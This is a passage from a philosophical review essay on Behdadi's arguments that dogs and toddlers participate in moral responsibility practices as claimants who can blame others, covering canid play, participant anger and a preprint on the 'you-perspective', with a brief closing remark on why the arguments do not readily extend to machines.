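On the restart account, Jethro bows because the game has stopped and he wants to resume it. Both accounts predict the same sequence of bite, pause, bow and play, so seeing it again would not help to choose between them. The studies by Byosiere and colleagues do not rule out the apology either, because the researchers coded only what came immediately before a bow. If Jethro bit Zeke and both dogs then stood still, the coders would have recorded the pause but not the bite. A better test would compare pauses after hard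 bites with other pauses. If Jethro were apologizing, he should bow more often after hard bites, and probably bite more gently for a while afterwards.

If bows only restart play, Behdadi loses the clearest example of a dog offering an excuse. Behdadi could still point to dogs avoiding cheats, handicapping themselves in play, and making friendly contact after fights. That might be enough for a system like Vargas's, but McKenna treats responsibility as a conversation, and the dog being blamed would contribute little to it.

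### The Function Argument

Behdadi's reply to the objection that these likenesses are real but superficial is what they call the Function Argument, which explains the likenesses by a shared way of life. Like humans, social canids live in groups, cooperate, divide tasks and regulate how they share food. African wild dogs sneeze in a kind of vote on whether to set off. Group living makes it easier to find food and fend off enemies, but it also brings competition and conflict. Behdadi argues that human blame and canid play rules both help to keep the peace, and that they do so through the same mechanisms. Humans and canids can recognize norms, become motivated to follow them, and communicate when someone breaks them.

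The shared function is plausible, but it doesn't establish shared mechanisms. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which helps keep the hive cooperating, but hardly anyone thinks bees have internalized a norm against laying. Behdadi therefore needs separate evidence about how canids sustain cooperation. The best evidence in the paper is that canids respond flexibly. They adjust to a partner's age, attention and mood, and they forgive repeat offenders less easily. This counts against a fixed reflex, though perhaps not against ordinary learning from experience.

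### Fear, reasons and control

Behdadi concludes that adult dogs have probably internalized the rules, despite the objection that they merely avoid punishment. According to this objection, a scolded dog that looks guilty may only have learned that a certain tone of voice means trouble. Psychologists who study animals have traditionally preferred simple explanations of this kind, and Behdadi agrees that puppies may start out this way. But a large dog has little to fear from a small one and still tends to hold back, and play rarely turns into fighting even when the dogs differ greatly in size or age.

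This reply does not rule out another motive. A large dog that hurts a small one loses a playmate, so it could hold back just because it wants to keep playing. Cases where a dog has nothing to gain would be more persuasive. Behdadi mentions bystanders that seem to console victims, and experiments in which dogs avoided people who had behaved badly toward their owners. A love of play doesn't explain these, although consoling a victim is not the same as blaming the attacker. This dispute is about what motivates dogs, and Behdadi's position on it does not depend on the practice-focused approach.

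Another objection is that dogs, unlike people, cannot give reasons when they are blamed. Behdadi replies that people can ask for and give reasons almost without words. For example, if someone shoves you in the back in a cafeteria queue, you might say "ouch" and turn round with a puzzled, disapproving look, and the other person might look surprised and raise their open hands. Behdadi thinks that Zeke and Jethro do something similar.

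The people in the queue could have put their exchange into words if the gestures had failed, but the dogs could not. This difference may not matter if the purpose of reasons is to repair a relationship, since a gesture may be enough for that, but it may matter if reasons have to show that the agent understood what was wrong with the shove. Behdadi acknowledges that a critic could avoid the reply by assuming that moral agency has purposes that the practice-focused approach leaves out.

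The most fundamental objection is that nobody deserves blame unless they acted freely and knew what they were doing, so following a norm is not enough if the behaviour comes from the wrong kind of process. Behdadi observes that this might seem to beg the question against the practice-focused approach, but concedes that a critic can direct it at the approach itself. They reply first that blame might be justified by its effects, such as turning young canids or children into competent participants, and so would not have to be deserved in the traditional sense. Second, psychologists have found that people often make moral judgments automatically, then give reasons that don't match what moved them, so a strict requirement of conscious deliberation would also exclude a lot of human conduct.

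A defender of the requirement can say that agents need the ability to reflect, even if they seldom use it. Someone who snaps at a friend without thinking can regret it that evening and decide to behave differently, and the play studies provide no evidence that a dog can do this. Behdadi says that the argument leaves room for reasonable disagreement because the approach itself is open to question. Whatever the play studies show, readers who believe that blame must be deserved have little reason to accept the first premise.

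### Moral rules, and agency by degrees

Readers who accept the approach can still ask whether the rules of play are moral rules. Members of a card club may scold and eventually shun someone who plays too slowly, without thinking that slow play is morally wrong. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, lists Behdadi's paper among recent work on animal morality, but begins by suggesting that dogs in a park follow tacit rules that "are not moral". Behdadi's best answer is that the rules of canid play are about hurting and deceiving others, which are also central concerns of human morality.

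In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) argues that an animal that comes to feel another's distress has access to the badness of suffering. If it can also recognize intentional action, it has access to what makes deliberately causing suffering wrong, and its anger can then express an expectation about how others should treat it. This argument makes it more plausible that some animals have moral norms of their own, but it relies on describing the animals' psychology, as a capacity-focused account would.

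Simoneau-Gilbert also argues that moral agency comes in degrees and can be separated from responsibility. In experiments from 1964, most of the rhesus monkeys tested stopped operating a device that gave them food when it also gave another monkey an electric shock. If agency and responsibility are separate, this restraint could be evidence of agency even if monkeys never blame each other. On Behdadi's account it would not be enough, because it doesn't show that the monkeys take part in a practice of holding one another responsible. Behdadi can more easily accept that agency comes in degrees, since they already say that a human is a moral agent to the extent that he or she participates in such practices.

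The philosopher Mark Rowlands draws a sharper distinction. In his view, some animals are "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons through emotions such as concern, but not moral agents, because they lack the understanding that responsibility requires. He discusses a dog in Chile that dragged an injured dog off a busy road. Delon argues that this middle category is unstable. If acting out of concern for the injured dog is enough to count as acting for a moral reason, then theories that base responsibility on good or ill will imply that the rescuer may be responsible too. If responsibility requires reflection, it is unclear why acting for moral reasons doesn't also require it. Delon is fairly optimistic about the first, more generous option, with some revisions. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, also rejects Rowlands's position, arguing that it confuses moral agency with moral autonomy,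 an ideal that only some humans can aim at.

Delon nevertheless warns against attributing morality to animals too freely. Psychologists have found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, so calling wolves moral agents might lead people to treat them worse.

Behdadi also leaves open how far canid agency matters to human practices, including those of people who live with dogs. Jethro might understand the rules of play but not what newspapers are for, so he could be answerable to Zeke for a hard bite without being answerable to his owner for a chewed newspaper. Simoneau-Gilbert goes further and argues that people may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible for what they do.

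## Can a being that should not be blamed still blame others?

Jethro's bite and the chewed newspaper raise the question of whether anyone may hold a dog responsible. Philosophers have paid much less attention to whether a dog can hold someone responsible. In *Blame as participant anger*, Behdadi (2024) argues that dogs and toddlers can blame others, even if nobody should blame them for most of what they do. Philosophers commonly reason that a being is not a moral agent if it would be unfair to blame it. Behdadi agrees that blaming toddlers and dogs is usually unfair, but denies that this puts them outside the moral community.

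### Claimants and defendants

Directing blame at someone requires a claimant, who blames, and a defendant, who is blamed. Behdadi observes that philosophers who ask whether a being is a moral agent usually ask only whether it could be a defendant. Behdadi therefore divides Strawson's participant stance into regarding someone as able to answer for what she does and regarding her as able to make moral demands on others. People may have reason to regard someone in the second way even when they should not regard her in the first.

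Behdadi develops this with two invented cases. Nour, who is three, watches her father bake a cake. He promises she can lick the frosting off the beaters, but out of habit he rinses them in the sink. Nour pouts, frowns and cries angrily at him. Molly, a dog, is resting on the couch when a visitor reaches for her head. She ducks away and licks her snout. He keeps reaching, so she pins back her ears and tries to deflect his hand, and then she growls. When he still doesn't stop, she snarls and snaps at the air.

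Behdadi chose cases in which neither adult does anything terrible because the question is whether Nour and Molly are blaming anyone, not whether the adults deserve it. Nour may be too hard on her father, who only forgot, but she is still blaming him even if the blame is unfair. Behdadi considers only open anger at someone, leaving aside unexpressed blame and cooler responses such as contempt.

### How an emotion can carry a message

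Behdadi adopts the philosopher Coleen Macnamara's idea that blame is a kind of message. Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* begins with ordinary messages such as a "No Trespassing" sign. The sign represents passers-by as staying off the lawn, and its function is to keep them off. It has that function because earlier signs often kept people off, which is partly why people still make such signs. Hearts likewise have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners reproduce. Such a function does not depend on what anyone intends at the time.

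Macnamara argues that resentment also has a content and a function. It represents another person as having done wrong, and its function is to get that person to accept this. The wrongdoer accepts it by feeling guilty, since guilt represents oneself as having done wrong. Philosophers call this acceptance "uptake". Uptake leads to apologies, which repair relationships and hold the community together, and the community teaches its members to care about moral values. People who care about those values are prone to resentment, so past resentment helps explain why people still feel it. Macnamara admits there is no specific experimental evidence that resentful faces make people feel guilty. The argument relies partly on everyday experience and partly on studies of simpler emotions, such as the finding that fearful faces make others afraid.

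Behdadi uses this account to describe participant anger, the kind of anger that amounts to blame. It typically involves feelings of heat and tension, a judgment that someone's conduct was offensive or seriously inappropriate, and a readiness to confront them. It conveys that the conduct fell short of the claimant's expectations, and it calls for a response. The claimant need not be aware of this function or motivated by it, so Nour can blame her father without planning to get an apology from him.

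Macnamara thinks an adequate response to blame requires sincere acknowledgment of fault, and concludes that only morally competent beings are candidates for blame. Behdadi also counts excuses and explanations, such as Nour's father saying that he didn't mean to break his promise. Behdadi's view fits everyday life better, because a good excuse often ends resentment. But it is harder on this view to tell whether a response has answered a child's complaint or just soothed her.

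### Blame or frustration?

An obvious objection is that Nour, who wanted frosting, and Molly, who wanted the hand to go away, are merely frustrated. The philosopher David Shoemaker points out that babies and bears get angry too, but perhaps only because something stops them from getting what they want. People also swear at broken headphones without blaming them.

Behdadi replies that frustration helps someone get past an obstacle and should fade once the obstacle is gone, whereas someone who blames wants a response, so blame should fade once the other party shows that they have understood. A driver who kicks a log blocking the road does not expect it to apologize. Behdadi predicts that Nour will stay angry if her father laughs at her or sends her to her room, but will calm down if he apologizes for forgetting. Molly should settle if the visitor quickly backs away, lowers his head, looks aside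 and speaks softly.

These predictions don't yet distinguish between the two explanations. Being laughed at doesn't get Nour any frosting, so she would stay angry under either explanation. When the visitor backs away, he acknowledges Molly's complaint, but he also takes away his hand.

A better test would vary the apology and the frosting separately. If Nour's father silently gave her a spoonful of frosting, her frustration should end but any blame should remain. A sincere apology when there was no frosting left should have the opposite effect. Behdadi acknowledges that blame and frustration often occur together, as when a student in a library resents a noisy visitor's lack of respect and is also annoyed at losing concentration. A real child would therefore probably show both, but researchers could still check whether an apology makes a difference when the amount of frosting stays the same.

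Even a clear negative result would not prove that Nour wasn't blaming her father, because blame can have the function of getting a response and still continue after the response comes. A "No Trespassing" sign stays up after a walker turns back, and adults often stay resentful after a sincere apology. The claim that blame stops once it gets a response is a separate claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

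### What the evidence shows about toddlers and dogs

Behdadi reports no experiment that distinguishes frustration from blame in this way, but they cite research on abilities that blame seems to need. Young children consider people's intentions in moral judgments, and they recognize apologies and react well to them. These findings make the interpretation of Nour quite plausible, since an apology would do little for a child who cared only about frosting. Many three-year-olds can also say "You promised!", which is fairly direct evidence of what they are angry about.

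Behdadi cites studies in which dogs respond differently to deliberate and accidental human actions, and evidence that dogs approach people in a conciliatory way after a conflict. Behdadi also notes that Molly kills or avoids mosquitoes without warning them, but gives the visitor several increasingly clear signals before she snaps. This suggests that she expects him to understand her.

But Molly could be communicating a threat rather than blame. A guard who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot!" is not accusing anyone. Like blame, a threat is aimed at someone who can understand it, often becomes more forceful when ignored, and tends to end when the other party shows they have understood. In a note in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, Brandenburg (2019) suggests that a person's anger at a dog probably conveys only a threat or a command. The same could be true of a dog's anger at a person. Behdadi's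 test can help distinguish communication from frustration, but not blame from a threat.

Better evidence would show that Molly cares about how the visitor treated her, not only about what he might do next. For example, she might stay colder toward a visitor who saw her warnings and ignored them than toward one who was looking the other way. The studies of intention are relevant but inconclusive, because knowing whether someone acted on purpose also helps a dog predict what he will do. Behdadi also relies on their earlier work on canid play, which also leaves the animals' motives unclear. Behdadi's case is therefore considerably stronger for toddlers than for dogs.

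### Do blaming and being blamed need the same skills?

Michael McKenna's view that responsibility works like a conversation leads to another objection. As Behdadi explains it, McKenna compares a moral agent to a competent speaker, who can both express herself and understand others. He thinks the skills for acting responsibly and for holding others responsible depend on each other in a similar way. So if Nour lacks the skills that would make it appropriate to blame her, she also seems to lack the skills to blame her father.

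Behdadi concedes that the same basic features appear to enable an individual both to blame and to be blamed. But they deny this means that any two members of a moral community must be equally accountable to each other. Blame is appropriate only if the other party can understand it and it is fair to subject them to the hurt it causes. Both conditions depend on circumstances as well as skills.

Suppose an adult and a toddler are each asked to leave freshly baked cookies alone for half an hour. This is much harder for the toddler, who has less control over her impulses. If she takes a cookie, it probably doesn't show ill will or disrespect, so it would be unfair to blame her as one might blame the adult. But her weak self-control doesn't stop her from noticing when someone breaks a promise to her.

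Dogs often have trouble understanding blame. If Molly jumps up on a guest and the guest gets angry, she may not recognize the anger as blame. She may recognize it but not know what it is about, or she may understand all this and still be too excited to respond well. A person who greets a dog rudely can get far more help, including from other people and books on how dogs communicate. Behdadi concludes that toddlers and dogs are mostly "claimant-heavy" participants, who can make more demands than others can fairly make of them.

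This reply works well for a being that has the relevant skills but can't use them reliably, like the toddler with the cookies, but not for a being that lacks them altogether. If both roles depend on the same basic features, a being that could never understand blame could not direct it at anyone either. Behdadi therefore seems committed to saying that Nour and Molly could be defendants to a small extent, perhaps with other toddlers and other dogs.

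Brandenburg gives a reason to accept this about children. In one example, an excited four-year-old shouts on a train and keeps pushing his father's shoulder. His father tells him, with some anger, that he is bothering people. The boy looks around and whispers for the next 15 minutes, until the train approaches a big station and he gets loud again. No one could have expected him to notice the other passengers' needs without help, so he doesn't deserve blame, but he can respond to reproach. Brandenburg holds that milder criticism of this kind is appropriate even where blame would be undeserved. If so, a small child can take both roles to some degree, which is compatible with both McKenna's link between the skills and Behdadi's unequal accountability.

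Adults with late-stage dementia are a harder case. Behdadi lists them among those who may qualify as participants, but gives no example of them comparable to Nour or Molly. The evidence about children and dogs does not apply to them, because they are losing abilities rather than developing them and may differ greatly in which abilities they have kept.

If toddlers and dogs make moral claims, adults may owe them a reply. A parent who treats every tantrum as bad behaviour, or an owner who punishes every growl, could be silencing legitimate complaints. Behdadi connects this with what the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell calls claimant injustice, in which others ignore, misinterpret or suppress a marginalized person's moral demands. Domesticated animals may be especially at risk of this because people have bred them to be docile.

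### Seeing someone as a "you"

In the preprint *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi makes a broader claim. It covers every moral patient, including those who can't direct anger at anyone. The preprint calls the claimant and defendant the "addressor" and "addressee", and it argues in five steps:

1. The participant stance gives people a distinct perspective on others, which they can't get from outside that stance.
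2. This perspective appears to be necessary for noticing a wider range of morally relevant facts about moral patients.
3. So people have moral reasons not to withhold it from moral patients.
4. A wholly objective stance withholds it.
5. So people should never treat a moral patient purely objectively, and should ascribe at least some moral agency to every one of them.

These reasons are what philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that they carry some weight but other considerations can outweigh them.

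Behdadi calls the special perspective the "you-perspective" and contrasts it with an "it-perspective". Someone deciding how to treat a friend takes the you-perspective by asking what the friend would say about the decision and how to justify it to them. This treats the friend as a possible critic. Asking what the friend needs to stay healthy, or how to make them happy, belongs to the it-perspective, which treats the friend as an object of care. Behdadi thinks both sets of questions are valuable and objects only to using the second set alone.

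As partial support, Behdadi cites a 2013 psychology study by Zhou and colleagues in which people's bias in their own favor shrank or disappeared when they imagined how another person saw them. This suggests that taking someone else's view can correct self-serving judgments, but it doesn't show that people learn more about a dog or a baby by imagining its criticisms.

Behdadi also uses the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of the campaign against slavery in the United States. White abolitionists tended to portray enslaved people as objects of pity, which Anderson thinks kept the argument focused on cruelty and welfare. Black abolitionists demanded respect, which forced others to deal with them as people who had claims. This example strongly supports listening to people who are making claims, but gives less support to treating a being as a claimant when it can't make any, and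 Behdadi acknowledges that difference.

Their two contemporary examples come closer. Charlie Swenson, a nonverbal man with a cognitive disability, attended a meeting to draft the United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people. He sat at the front, facing the delegates, with his mother and assistants. According to an account Behdadi cites, his presence conveyed needs that nobody could fully represent without him, and it prompted revisions. Behdadi thinks this was probably because the delegates began to see themselves as answerable to him. But his presence may also have shown them practical needs they had overlooked, and they could have noticed those needs from the it-perspective.

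The other example is a training method in which a child or an animal learns a "start button" behaviour, such as resting its chin on a surface, to signal that a medical examination or grooming session may go ahead. The handler stops when the signal stops. Trainers report that the method leads people to ask questions instead of giving commands. Behdadi's evidence is a trainer's book and a personal communication, not a controlled comparison. Since the animal really is giving or withholding permission, the handler is again responding to actual communication.

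The evidence therefore suggests that the you-perspective is often helpful, but it does not support the second step's tentative claim that the perspective is necessary. A vet may find a painful tooth by examining a dog as a patient, without imagining what it would say. The third step could still hold with a weaker premise, because people have some reason to use a perspective that often reveals facts they would otherwise miss.

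### From a useful perspective to actual agency

The last step is the weakest, because even if seeing every moral patient as a possible claimant helps people, it doesn't follow that every moral patient is a moral agent. A teacher may get better work from her pupils by assuming they are all gifted, but that wouldn't prove they are.

Behdadi concludes only that people have reasons to *ascribe* some agency to all moral patients, and maintains that agency and patiency are distinct concepts. But the preprint relies on the practice-focused definition, which limits agency to participants, and Behdadi concedes that some moral patients take part "not at all". It would be false under that definition to say that those patients have agency. The title's claim that patiency partially *grounds* agency is also stronger than anything the five steps establish.

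The preprint's explanation of how to adopt the you-perspective adds to the difficulty. Behdadi argues that people don't need a real complaint, because they can imagine one. A parent can ask what a baby will later think of a decision. Someone whose relative displays a racist statue can ask what a person harmed by such images would say. People can even imagine consulting the dead or an idealized version of someone. These ways of thinking are useful, but they don't require anyone to believe that the baby or the dead person can currently take part in a moral exchange. If people can get the benefits by imagining a claim, they don't need to ascribe agency.

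Imagined claims are also risky because the person imagining them decides what they are. An owner who enjoys dressing up a dog may easily imagine that the dog approves. Behdadi says that actual claims have value beyond that of imagined ones, which is a good reason to check imagined claims against the animal's behaviour wherever possible.

Behdadi has a better argument for a more modest conclusion. People who assume that a being can't make claims are unlikely to notice if it does. If they repeatedly ignore its attempts, it may become unruly or give up, and either response can seem to confirm that it had nothing to say. It therefore makes sense to approach moral patients as possible claimants and look carefully for signs that they are. This policy is a way to find out which beings have some agency, and it allows that a particular being may have none.

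Behdadi may have revised the argument since, but no final version seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the publication list on the Umeå University staff page did not include one, though this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the 2024 article.

### What the two papers say about machines

The 2024 article mentions machines only in its opening sentence, which lists them among the kinds of entity that philosophers typically say lack moral agency. Behdadi cites a few works on artificial agents there, but never asks whether a machine could be a claimant. The preprint does not mention machines or AI.

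Neither argument extends easily to machines. Behdadi defines blame as an episode of emotion, typically with bodily sensations. A chatbot could match the behavior in the test for blame by writing an indignant message and becoming friendly again when the user apologized, but its indignation, like its apologies, would be weak evidence of feeling. The preprint's argument applies only to moral patients, so it would give people a reason to treat a machine as a possible claimant only if the machine could be wronged.
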